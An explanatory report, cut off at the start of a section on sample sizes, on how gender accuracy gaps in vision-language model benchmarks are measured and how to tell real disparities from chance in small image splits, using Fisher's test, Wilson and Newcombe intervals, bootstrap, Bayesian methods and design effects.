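# Gender gaps in vision-language model accuracy: telling a systematic disparity from noise in small benchmark splits

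## What a gender gap in accuracy is and how it is measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. Some, such as chatbots that accept photographs, answer in text. Others, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, score how well a text fits an image. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with questions and, usually, right answers. When the images show people, an evaluator can sort them by gender, compute the model's accuracy on each group and subtract one figure from the other. Many evaluators read the difference as bias. Comparing accuracy between groups is an older practice than these models. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) cites Buolamwini and Gebru, who reported in 2018 that commercial gender classifiers had large accuracy gaps between demographic groups.

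The images in a benchmark that show people of one labelled gender form a split. Suppose a model is right on $c_m$ of the $n_m$ images of men and on $c_w$ of the $n_w$ images of women. The accuracy gap, in percentage points, is

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \left(\frac{c_m}{n_m} - \frac{c_w}{n_w}\right)$$

Papers differ on the order of subtraction, so every gap below is accuracy on men minus accuracy on women, with the sign reversed where the original paper subtracts the other way. A positive gap means that the model is more accurate on men.

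Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested the open model Qwen-VL on 69 photographs of men at work and 69 of women, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "his" and "her" as the next word of a caption. It made no errors on the men and two on the women. The gap, men's accuracy minus women's, is 100 × (69/69 − 67/69), or +2.9 percentage points. Each photograph changes a group's accuracy by 1.45 points, so two errors produce the whole gap.

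### Gender labels

Computing a gender gap requires a gender label for each photograph. Most benchmarks use perceived gender, which an annotator judges from appearance. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for recognising people in images, and VisoGender, the pronoun benchmark behind the Qwen-VL example, both use such labels. Other labels come from captions, so they depend on the caption writer's choice of words. For Densely Captioned Images (DCI), a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions, Xiang and colleagues searched two captions per photograph for words such as "man" or "she" and kept the photograph only if both captions indicated the same gender.

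Perceived gender labels can be wrong. A correct answer is then marked wrong, and if annotators misjudge one gender more often than the other, their mistakes alone can create a gap. Two mislabelled photographs of women could produce the +2.9 above. Labels with only two values also leave out non-binary people or force them into a group, so a gap computed from these labels can't show how a model treats them. A few datasets, such as FHIBE, record what the people in the images reported about themselves.

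In preparing COCOBias, a gender-annotated subset of the COCO collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and colleagues filtered out images that annotators had marked "Unsure" or "Both", along with those whose captions disagreed. The remaining images show people whose gender annotators found easy to judge. Accuracy on these images probably overstates accuracy on people in general, and the gender gap among the harder cases could be larger, smaller or reversed.

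### Three measurements that share a name

Papers use "gender bias" for at least three different quantities, and only two of them are accuracy gaps.

In the Qwen-VL example, the model had to choose a pronoun, so the correct answer was the gender label itself. Captioning tests are similar. Xiang and colleagues prompted models to describe each COCOBias or DCI photograph in one sentence, then checked the caption against lists of masculine and feminine terms. On such tasks, a response tendency, meaning a tendency to give one answer whatever the image shows, directly affects the gap. A model that writes "her" under every photograph is right on all of the women and none of the men, so its gap is −100 points even though it cannot tell women from men.

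Other tests use questions whose answers have nothing to do with gender. Xiang and colleagues took images that each show one person from VisualCoT, a set of question-answering problems, with questions such as whether the person is sitting or standing. They replaced "man" and "woman" in each test question with neutral words and had a separate language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. A gap in these scores can come from poorer perception of one gender or from harder questions in one split, but not from a habit of saying "his". *FACET* also belongs with these tests. For the concept "teacher", it compares recall between perceived groups, where recall is the share of actual teachers whom the model recognises as teachers. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) uses a more indirect test, which attaches a face to multiple-choice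 exam questions as if it were the user's photograph. The face has no bearing on a physics problem, so accuracy should not depend on it.

The remaining quantity is a difference in how often a model gives a particular answer. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) shows prompts such as "Is this person selfish?". A photograph can't answer that question, so there is no right answer and no accuracy to compare. An evaluator can still count how often the model answers "yes" for men and for women. A large difference may well reveal a stereotype, but it is a gap in answer rates, not in accuracy.

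When a question has a right answer, a gender gap in accuracy is easy to confuse with a gap in how often a model says "yes". *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could identify blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits. It measured fairness with the demographic parity ratio, which is the lowest rate of positive answers in any group divided by the highest. The ideal is 100%. Suppose that 25% of the women and 5% of the men in a test set are blond. A model that makes no errors says "yes" for 25% of the women and 5% of the men, so its parity ratio is only 20% even though its accuracy gap is zero.

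*FairLens*, by Khazaie and colleagues, makes some unanswerable questions scorable by offering "Cannot tell" as an option. That answer counts as correct wherever a face alone cannot support a judgement, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor. This makes it possible to measure correctness, which they call soundness, as well as differences in answer rates.

### VisoGender and the size of the splits

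*VisoGender* (Hall et al., 2023) is the standard test of pronoun choice and illustrates why splits are small. It contains 690 images covering 23 occupations. In 230 of them, a single person appears with an object of the trade, and the model has to complete a caption such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". Each combination of occupation and gender has five images, which gives 115 images of men and 115 of women. The other 460 show two people, as in "the doctor and his/her patient", with five images for each of the four gender pairings in each occupation. The pronoun refers to the doctor, and the patient is included to make the task harder. The benchmark also has a retrieval task, in which a model ranks images against a caption that leaves gender open. This task has no right answer, so it yields no accuracy gap.

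The usual VisoGender score is the gap within each occupation, averaged over occupations. With five images per gender, the gap for a single occupation moves in steps of 20 points, and a claim about how a model treats plumbers, for example, would rest on ten photographs. The average over occupations equals the overall gap as long as every cell holds the same number of images. The cells are becoming unequal because the benchmark depends on links to images on the web. Xiang and colleagues could retrieve only 670 of the 690 images, and by their counts all 20 missing images were from the two-person set. They also set aside two images per combination to use as worked examples in prompts. A "VisoGender gap" can therefore come from 115 photographs per gender in one paper and 69 in another.

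| Benchmark | What the model does | Images of men | Images of women | Points per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisoGender, one person, full set | chooses a pronoun | 115 | 115 | 0.87 |
| VisoGender, one person, split of Xiang and colleagues | chooses a pronoun | 69 | 69 | 1.45 |
| VisoGender, two people, same study | chooses a pronoun | 126 | 130 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| DCI, same study | writes a caption | 119 | 119 | 0.84 |
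| COCOBias, same study | writes a caption | 1,065 | 1,065 | 0.09 |
| VisualCoT, same study | answers a question | 1,056 | 1,056 | 0.09 |
| FairLens | answers 38 multiple-choice questions per face | 855 | 650 | 0.12 / 0.15 |

The last column gives the change in a split's accuracy when the model gets one more image right. Even a large collection can yield a small test set. DCI, for example, began with 7,805 photographs, but only 371 were left after Xiang and colleagues removed those with several people or without a clear gender in the captions. They then balanced the genders and reserved some images for prompts, which left 119 test images per gender.

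A benchmark's total size can mislead in other ways. Sasse and colleagues describe VLStereoSet, a test of stereotyped captions, as having about 1,000 images, but these cover profession, race and religion as well as gender. PATA, a set of everyday scenes, has about 5,000 images. UTKFace has more than 20,000 portraits, of which they used a sample of 2,000. *GenderBias-VL* contains 34,581 pairs of questions that differ in the gender shown or mentioned, but these are spread over 177 occupations, or roughly 195 pairs each. A count of questions also differs from a count of images. *FairLens* collects 57,190 multiple-choice answers per model from only 1,505 faces, and a model that misjudges a face on one question may well misjudge it on the next.

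### Which way the subtraction runs

Hall and colleagues subtract accuracy on women from accuracy on men, and this report does the same. Xiang and colleagues subtract the error rate on women from the error rate on men, which reverses the sign because an error rate is 100% minus accuracy. In their table, they label negative values male bias and report −2.90 for the Qwen-VL example, which is equivalent to an accuracy gap of +2.9.

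Sasse and colleagues write that a positive VisoGender score means a model "is more accurate for females", but their results fit the opposite reading. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, chose the female option 95% of the time and scored −0.92 on the one-person images, with an overall accuracy of 49.6%. If the splits are equal in size, its accuracies for the two genders are about 3.5% and 95.6%. A model that nearly always chooses the female option must have the higher accuracy on women, so the score is men's accuracy minus women's. In their discussion, they also describe two models with negative scores as better on women and one with a positive score as better on men. The sentence that defines the metric therefore has the sign reversed, and anyone who relied on it would report every result in the table backwards.

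*FACET* contains a smaller slip. It defines disparity as one group's recall minus another's and gives 0 as perfect fairness, but its explanation uses 1 as the dividing line between favouring one group and favouring the other. That line would be right for a ratio, but a difference between two recalls can never exceed 1, so the explanation, taken literally, implies that no model could favour the first group.

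Some metrics discard the direction of the gap. The exam-question score of Hirota, Boone and colleagues measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the mean of the groups, and *FairLens* reports the largest absolute difference between any two groups. Such scores don't show whether two models err in the same direction, and opposite gaps don't cancel when the scores are averaged over topics. When the sign matters, the quickest way to check it is to find a model with a known, lopsided response tendency and see which sign its score has, which worked for Gemini.

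### Neutral answers and refusals

Xiang and colleagues count a caption as an error only if it names the wrong gender or names both. If a model describes a photograph of a woman reading as "a person reading a book", the caption counts as correct, as does a tie between "his" and "her". Accepting neutral captions is defensible, since they misgender nobody, but it has a large effect on the gap because models do not use neutral words equally often for men and women.

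The counts that Xiang and colleagues report for DCI, with 119 photographs per gender and no worked examples in the prompt, imply the following gap under each rule.

| Model | Captions naming a gender (men / women) | Errors (men / women) | Gap if neutral is right | Gap if neutral is wrong | Gap if neutral is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 22 / 54 | 0 / 2 | +1.7 | −25.2 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 43 / 71 | 0 / 1 | +0.8 | −22.7 | +1.4 |
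| InternVL3.5 | 20 / 23 | 0 / 1 | +0.8 | −1.7 | +4.3 |
| MiniCPM-o | 73 / 77 | 2 / 1 | −0.8 | −4.2 | −1.4 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 22 / 16 | 1 / 1 | 0.0 | +5.0 | +1.7 |

Idefics3 named a gender in 22 captions for men, all correctly, and in 54 for women, 52 of them correctly. The gap in accuracy depends on how the remaining, gender-neutral captions are scored. If they count as correct, accuracy is 119/119 on men and 117/119 on women. If they count as wrong, it is 22/119 on men and 52/119 on women, so men go from a slight advantage to a 25-point deficit. If they are excluded, it is 22/22 on men and 52/54 on women.

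Each rule measures something different. Counting neutral captions as right gives the rate at which the model misgenders people. Counting them as wrong mostly measures how readily the model mentions gender, which is where the real difference between men and women lies for Idefics3. Dropping them gives accuracy only on captions that mention gender, so the model in effect selects the photographs. The 22 men and 54 women left for Idefics3 may therefore differ in how clearly they can be seen. Xiang and colleagues drop neutral captions in one comparison because the change they were testing also made models mention gender less often. Readers can work out all three gaps if a paper reports the number of right, wrong and neutral answers for each gender, but a single accuracy figure does not show which rule was used.

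Refusals raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hirota, Boone and colleagues drew 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks and counted any output that could not be used to compare groups as a refusal. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. Three open models refused between 35% and 94%.

Dropping refusals can distort a comparison between groups if the model refuses more often for one group than another. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of how models describe people of different racial and ethnic groups, Qwen2-VL refused 35% of the time for images of Black people and 51% for images of Asian people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rates ranged from 49% to 65% across groups. These differences are by race and do not establish the same pattern for gender, but they rule out assuming that answers are missing at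 random.

Even modest refusal rates leave a wide range of possible gaps. If a model answers 100 of 115 questions in each split, 95 correctly for men and 90 for women, the gap among answered questions is +5 percentage points. The gap across all 115 questions would be −8.7 points if the model would have answered all the remaining questions wrong for men and right for women, and +17.4 points in the opposite case.

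Sasse and colleagues record whichever permitted option has the highest probability under the model, so a model that tends to refuse is still recorded as answering. They suspect that safety filtering explains why Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the female option so consistently, in which case the −92 points reflect a side effect of that filtering.

### From a gap to a claim of bias

An evaluator who finds that the scores differ and concludes that the model is biased relies on four premises, usually without stating them.

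1. The gap is not chance. Another set of photographs of the same kind would show it too.
2. The gap does not depend on one prompt or on a response tendency. It survives reasonable rewordings, and it reflects how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones for each gender.
3. The two sets of images are otherwise alike. If the men stand in brighter light or come with easier questions, the gap may have nothing to do with gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examine colour, objects and background as features of this kind.
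4. The gap was not picked from many. Xiang and colleagues report 27 gaps for models without worked examples in the prompt, and the largest of 27 will look impressive even if no model treats men and women differently.

A gap that persists with new images and reworded prompts is a systematic disparity. To attribute it to the gender of the people shown, the evaluator also needs images that are comparable in other respects. If the gap does not persist or the images are not comparable, the gap is poor evidence of bias. The model may still be unfair, because a badly designed comparison can hide a real disparity, or the disparity may be too small to detect with that split.

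The size of a gap in points does not show whether it harms anyone. A model can treat all groups almost equally and still treat them badly. In *FairLens*, Llama-3.2-Vision assigned people a role or status that the image could not support on 99% of the relevant questions, and its rates for different demographic groups were within 0.7 points of each other. Khazaie and colleagues also note that where adverse answers are rare, a small absolute difference can mean that one group receives them several times as often. For example, if a model labels 0.1% of women and 0.5% of men as suspects, the difference is only 0.4 points, but a man is five times as likely to get the label.

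## How far a gap moves by chance in a small split

A claim of bias requires that the gap not be due to chance. A new set of photographs would contain a few more or fewer hard ones, so the measured gap would change even if the model treated men and women alike. This change is called sampling variation, and its typical size is the standard error.

### The standard error of a gap

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's long-run accuracy on images of men is $p_M$, one such score has variance $p_M(1-p_M)$. Averaging over $n_M$ independent images divides that variance by $n_M$. The same holds for women. The two splits contain different photographs, so their errors are independent, and the variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error of the gap, in percentage points:

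$$\text{SE} = 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M} + \frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}}$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time on both genders and a test set with 119 images of each, the size of the DCI test set, each term under the root is 0.09/119 and the standard error is 3.9 points. A 95% confidence interval is constructed so that it would contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. It usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured gap, which here is 7.6 points. A measured gap of 5 points would therefore be compatible with a true gap of zero or of 12 points.

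The table gives that half-width for three split sizes, assuming equal accuracy on men and women.

| Images per gender | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | ±16.7 | ±10.0 | ±3.3 |
| 119 | ±12.7 | ±7.6 | ±2.5 |
| 1,065 | ±4.2 | ±2.5 | ±0.8 |

The last column is unreliable for small splits. With 69 images and 99% accuracy, the model makes less than one error per gender on average, and the normal distribution, from which the factor 1.96 comes, fits such low counts poorly.

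### Gaps counted in images

The main table of Xiang and colleagues lists gaps in percentage points to two decimals, but some of these gaps amount to only a few photographs. A gap of 0.84 points is one photograph on DCI, while a gap of 0.94 points is ten on COCOBias. On the one-person VisoGender images, with 69 per gender, four of the six models have gaps of one to three photographs, Phi-3.5-vision has a gap of nine, and MiniCPM-o has a gap of 19.

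Fisher's exact test works on such counts. Qwen-VL made two errors on the 138 one-person VisoGender images, both on images of women. If gender made no difference, the errors would be equally likely to fall on any two of the 138 images. The chance that both show women is (69/138) × (68/137), or 24.8%, and the chance that both show men is the same, so both errors would fall on one gender about half the time. This probability, 0.50, is the p-value, which is the chance of dividing the errors at least as unevenly as observed if gender made no difference. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against chance. Phi-3.5-vision's nine errors were all on images of men, which gives a p-value of 0.003.

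The next table applies the test to every zero-shot result (no worked examples in the prompt) that has a right-or-wrong score. The error counts were calculated from the rates in the appendix to Xiang and colleagues' paper. Each cell gives errors on men, then errors on women, with the p-value in brackets.

| Model | COCOBias (1,065 / 1,065) | DCI (119 / 119) | VisoGender, one person (69 / 69) | VisoGender, two people (126 / 130) |
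|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1 / 11 (0.006) | 4 / 3 (1.00) | 0 / 2 (0.50) | 14 / 26 (0.06) |
| MiniCPM-o | 5 / 6 (1.00) | 2 / 1 (1.00) | 0 / 19 (<0.001) | 1 / 60 (<0.001) |
| Idefics3 | 1 / 19 (<0.001) | 0 / 2 (0.50) | 0 / 1 (1.00) | 15 / 26 (0.09) |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0 / 1 (1.00) | 1 / 1 (1.00) | 9 / 0 (0.003) | 53 / 8 (<0.001) |
| InternVL3.5 | 2 / 2 (1.00) | 0 / 1 (1.00) | 2 / 5 (0.44) | 20 / 25 (0.5) |
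| Qwen3-VL | 3 / 1 (0.62) | 0 / 1 (1.00) | 2 / 0 (0.50) | 23 / 19 (0.5) |

Six of the 24 gaps have p-values below 0.05. Four are for MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-vision on pronouns. These two models err in opposite directions, probably because each favours one pronoun. The other two gaps are for Qwen-VL and Idefics3 on COCOBias, where both models make more errors on women.

No model has a statistically significant gender gap on DCI. Five of the six made at most three errors there, too few to produce a small p-value however they are divided between the two groups of 119. A model that makes no errors on one gender has to make six on the other before the p-value drops below 0.05. A DCI gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that these models are equally accurate for men and women.

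Chance variation also weakens some of the paper's verbal summaries. Xiang and colleagues observe that InternVL3.5 never shows a bias towards women. Its gap is zero or positive on all four of these datasets, but none of the four gaps can be distinguished from chance.

### Why the error rate matters as well as the gap

Qwen-VL's 0.94-point gap on COCOBias is stronger evidence of a systematic disparity (p-value 0.006) than Idefics3's 8.1-point gap on the two-person VisoGender images (p-value 0.09). One reason is that COCOBias has about eight times as many images. Another is that the variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is accuracy, is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so chance produces smaller gaps when a model rarely errs.

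If Qwen-VL had made 101 errors on men and 111 on women, instead of 1 and 11, on the same 1,065 images, the gap would still be 0.94 points. But its standard error would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −1.6 to +3.5. Because that interval includes zero, the ten-error difference could easily be due to chance, which is much less likely with the actual counts of 1 and 11.

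To judge whether a gap is significant, readers need the error rate for each gender as well as the gap and the split size. Xiang and colleagues report these error rates in their appendix, but not beside the gaps in the main table.

### Graded answers and the permutation test

Fisher's test needs counts of right and wrong answers, so the graded scores of VisualCoT call for a permutation test instead. The evaluator keeps every image's score, shuffles the gender labels among the images, and recomputes the gap. After repeating this, say, 10,000 times, the evaluator calculates the p-value as the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one, in either direction. When scores are right-or-wrong and the splits are the same size, this procedure estimates the same p-value that Fisher's test calculates.

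An evaluator can also adapt shuffling to a benchmark's design, for example by shuffling VisoGender's labels separately within each occupation. This keeps the balance of men and women in each occupation and prevents occupations where the model often fails for both genders from distorting the comparison.

A permutation test needs the individual scores, but the published averages are enough to test one gap. A score between 0 and 1 with average $p$ cannot have a variance above $p(1-p)$, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers gives an upper limit on the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models applied this formula to fractional scores, which made their error bars too wide. On VisualCoT, Phi-3.5-vision averaged 43.6% on 1,056 images of men and 50.0% on 1,056 images of women, a gap of −6.4 points. The standard error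 of this gap is at most 2.2 points, and the widest possible interval, −10.7 to −2.2, excludes zero.

Qwen3-VL's gap of −1.6 points on the same questions is well inside that margin. MiniCPM-o's gap of +0.3 points is not very informative, because the model scored about 1% on both genders without worked examples, which left almost no room for a gap. Seven of the 27 zero-shot gaps, including VisualCoT's, are statistically significant when each is tested alone.

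### Intervals that work with few errors

A p-value indicates whether chance could explain a gap, but the evaluator needs a confidence interval to see how large the true gap might be. The standard formula for that interval is unreliable when there are very few errors, and Qwen-VL made only two. Because the model was right on all 69 men, the formula sets their contribution to the standard error to zero, which amounts to assuming that the model never misgenders a man. The resulting interval for the +2.9-point gap, from −1.1 to +6.9 points, is therefore too narrow.

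In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval for a single accuracy. The standard recipe computes the standard error from the observed accuracy $\hat p$. Wilson's method instead asks, for each possible true accuracy, whether the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that this true accuracy implies. The values that pass form the interval. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

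$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 69 right out of 69, this gives 94.7% to 100%. For 67 out of 69, it gives 90.0% to 99.2%.

Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the gap. Call the Wilson limits $l_M, u_M$ for men and $l_W, u_W$ for women. The true gap is smallest if accuracy on men is really lower than it looks and accuracy on women really higher, so the lower limit combines those two distances, and the upper limit combines the opposite two:

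$$\text{lower} = (\hat p_M - \hat p_W) - \sqrt{(\hat p_M - l_M)^2 + (u_W - \hat p_W)^2}$$

$$\text{upper} = (\hat p_M - \hat p_W) + \sqrt{(u_M - \hat p_M)^2 + (\hat p_W - l_W)^2}$$

For Qwen-VL, the gap ranges from −2.8 to +10.0 points. The same method gives +17 to +39 points for MiniCPM-o on these images and −23 to −5 points for Phi-3.5-vision. The direction of those last two gaps is clear, but their size is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

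The bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling. The evaluator draws 69 images of men at random from the 69 in the split, putting each one back before the next draw, does the same for women, and computes the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval, which for Qwen-VL is 0 to +7.2. The interval cannot include a negative gap because no resample of 69 correct answers contains an error. Like the standard recipe, the bootstrap has the weakness of treating errors that happened not to occur as impossible.

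A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about each accuracy before seeing the data. A common choice makes every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $c$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+c$ and $1+w$. For Qwen-VL that means Beta(70, 1) for men and Beta(68, 3) for women. The evaluator draws many pairs of values from these distributions, subtracts the women's value from the men's in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences, here −2.2 to +8.9 points. The draws also give the probability that the model is truly more accurate on men, which a p-value does not, and under this prior it is 88%.

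| Method | 95% interval for Qwen-VL's gap of +2.9 |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | −1.1 to +6.9 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to +7.2 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −2.2 to +8.9 |
| Newcombe | −2.8 to +10.0 |

The 88% is compatible with the p-value of 0.50 because they measure different things. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally accurate for men and women. The 88% is the Bayesian probability that the true gap favours men, assuming that the gap is not exactly zero. Two errors for women and none for men make a gap in favour of men more likely than the reverse, but its size remains uncertain and could easily be a fraction of a point.

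### How often each interval is right

Simulation can show which types of interval are reliable, because the true accuracy is known. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, for a total of 80,000. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. CLT stands for the Central Limit Theorem, which justifies the standard method by showing that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve.

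Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated level even in the smallest test sets. The pattern was similar for the difference between two independent accuracies, which is how a gender gap is calculated. Intervals from Fisher's test always reach at least their stated level, but they tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues describe Newcombe's method as better than the standard one but harder to implement, and recommend Bayesian intervals for small test sets.

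An average over all accuracies understates the problem for captioning, where accuracies are close to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% gets all 119 images in a DCI split right about 30% of the time (0.99^119). When it does, the standard interval shrinks to the single value 100% and misses the true accuracy, so its real coverage at that accuracy is about 70%. The standard interval can also give the wrong verdict on a gap. If a model makes no errors on one split of 119 images and four on another, the standard interval for the gap just excludes zero, while Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12.

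Miller recommends the standard method and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Miller's formulas assume many questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for benchmarks with thousands. For gender gaps, however, the number of images is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough, because a split of 1,065 images with one error is still a small sample of errors. Newcombe's interval or a Bayesian one takes no extra work and works whether errors are few or many.

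### The reversals between COCOBias and DCI

Xiang and colleagues report that the gender gap reverses direction between the two captioning datasets for three of the six models (Qwen-VL, MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-VL), and they give this as a reason not to diagnose a model from a single dataset. On DCI, each of these three models has a gap of only one photograph, so one different caption per model would have erased the reversal.

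Qwen-VL is the strongest case for a reversal, because its COCOBias gap is not a chance result; Newcombe's interval for it is +0.3 to +1.7 points, which excludes zero. On DCI, its gap is −0.84 points, with an interval from −6.1 to +4.2 that contains the entire COCOBias interval. The two gaps differ by 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the difference is less than one standard error from zero. For MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-VL, the differences are about 0.9 and 1.0 points, with standard errors of 1.5 and 0.9. Neither is distinguishable from no change, and for both models the COCOBias gap could also be chance.

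The ratio of Qwen-VL's errors on women to its errors on men does look different in the two datasets. Women account for 11 of its 12 errors on COCOBias but only three of seven on DCI, and Fisher's test on those four counts gives a p-value of 0.04. The model's errors may be more evenly split on DCI, but this is one marginal result from three comparisons. It also does not show a reversal, since four errors on men against three on women are no evidence that the model does worse on men.

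The agreement that Xiang and colleagues find for Idefics3 has equally weak support from DCI. The model's 19 errors to one on COCOBias leave little doubt about the direction there, but it has only two errors to none on DCI, and a split that uneven would occur half the time by chance.

Other evidence still supports their advice. Phi-3.5-vision's gap has an interval of −0.3 to +0.5 points on COCOBias, where neutral captions count as correct, and −23 to −5 points on the one-person VisoGender images. These intervals are far apart, so the contrast between captioning and pronoun choice is real for this model.

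When two models are compared on the same images, the photographs that are hard for one are often hard for the other, so Miller recommends computing the difference between their scores image by image. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the comparison under Miller's formula. The paper's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic error. Pairing can't reduce the variance of the gap between men and women for a single model, since each photograph belongs to only one split.

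### Several questions about the same image

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. The 38 answers that *FairLens* collects about each face may not be, in which case the calculated standard error would be too small.

Suppose that every image receives $m$ questions and that any two scores on the same image have correlation $r$. The variance of the image's average score is then the variance for $m$ independent answers multiplied by

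$$1 + (m-1)r$$

This factor is the design effect. It equals 1 when $r$ is 0, so no information is lost, and rises to $m$ when $r$ is 1, so 38 questions about a face give no more information than one.

Plausible values for $r$ are easiest to find in text benchmarks. Miller compared naive standard errors with ones that allow for clustering on three of them, using Anthropic models. For DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into ten languages, and 1.1 for RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios and solving for $r$ gives correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. It is unknown whether faces behave like passages of text, but the range shows how much clustering could matter. The last column below assumes 90% accuracy on the 855 men and 650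 women in *FairLens*.

| Correlation $r$ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% half-width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 57,190 | ±0.5 |
| 0.09 | 4.3 | 13,200 | ±1.0 |
| 0.28 | 11.4 | 5,000 | ±1.7 |
| 0.54 | 21.0 | 2,700 | ±2.3 |
| 1 | 38 | 1,505 | ±3.1 |

A gap of 1.5 points would look like strong evidence of a disparity under the first assumption but could easily be chance under the third. An evaluator who has the raw answers can avoid guessing $r$ by averaging each face's 38 scores into one and computing the standard error from the 1,505 averages. A permutation test should likewise shuffle gender labels across whole faces, not single answers.

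This correction needs many clusters. In simulations with few clusters, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely, and that only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters reached their stated coverage at every sample size. This is unlikely to matter with 1,505 faces, but it is more of a concern for VisoGender, whose photographs come from only 23 occupations. A model that writes "his" for every plumber will fail on all the female plumbers together. The photographs are reasonable units for a claim about those 23 occupations, but a claim about occupations in general rests on 23 units at most.

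Xiang and colleagues avoided the problem in VisualCoT by keeping only the longest question for each image. Their captioning tests also use one answer per photograph.

### Does a fixed benchmark have sampling error?

One can object that none of this applies to a benchmark. COCOBias is a fixed set of images and every model sees all of it, so there is nothing to estimate. Xiang and colleagues also had the models choose the most probable word at each step, so running the test again should give the same captions. On this view, Qwen-VL's gap on the one-person VisoGender images is +2.9 points with no margin of error.

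That is true of the model's accuracy on those photographs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls benchmark accuracy in AI 800-3. NIST distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the accuracy the model would have across the wider range of items the benchmark represents. Miller makes the same distinction by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, unlimited population of questions. A claim that a model is biased against women concerns photographs the model has not been tested on, so it is a claim about generalized accuracy. Someone describing only the benchmark can omit the interval, but the finding is then only that the model got two particular photographs wrong.

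Some of these datasets were made using an actual random draw. To balance the DCI test set, Xiang and colleagues randomly discarded 58 of the 177 available photographs of men. Qwen-VL's gap on DCI is one photograph, so a different draw from the same 177 could have removed or reversed it.

The permutation test can also be interpreted without treating the photographs as a sample from a wider population. If we keep the 138 photographs and Qwen-VL's answers fixed and randomly divide the photographs into two groups of 69, both of the model's errors fall in the same group about half the time. Even for these photographs alone, then, dividing them by gender separates the errors no better than a random division often does.

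Repeatable answers remove one source of variation. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Forcing the model to give its most probable answer also removes the randomness, but it can increase the variance between questions, because a 60% chance of being right becomes a certain success and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples.

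Published error bars may describe yet another source of variation. For the experiments with worked examples in the prompt, Xiang and colleagues report standard deviations after the "±", calculated over five runs with different examples but the same test images. With six examples of women in the prompt, Qwen-VL's gap on COCOBias is 0.94 ± 0.00 points, because changing the examples left the error rates unchanged. The gap still consists of one error against 11, and its uncertainty from the choice of images is about 0.3 points.

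Treating a split as a random draw from a wider population makes intervals too narrow when the selection of photographs is biased. If the caption filter for DCI, for example, favours easy photographs of one gender, a larger collection gathered in the same way would show the same distorted gap with a smaller standard error.

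## How many images are needed to detect a gap or rule one out

An evaluator can also use the standard error formula before collecting any images, to find out how many a given gap requires.

### The sample-size formula

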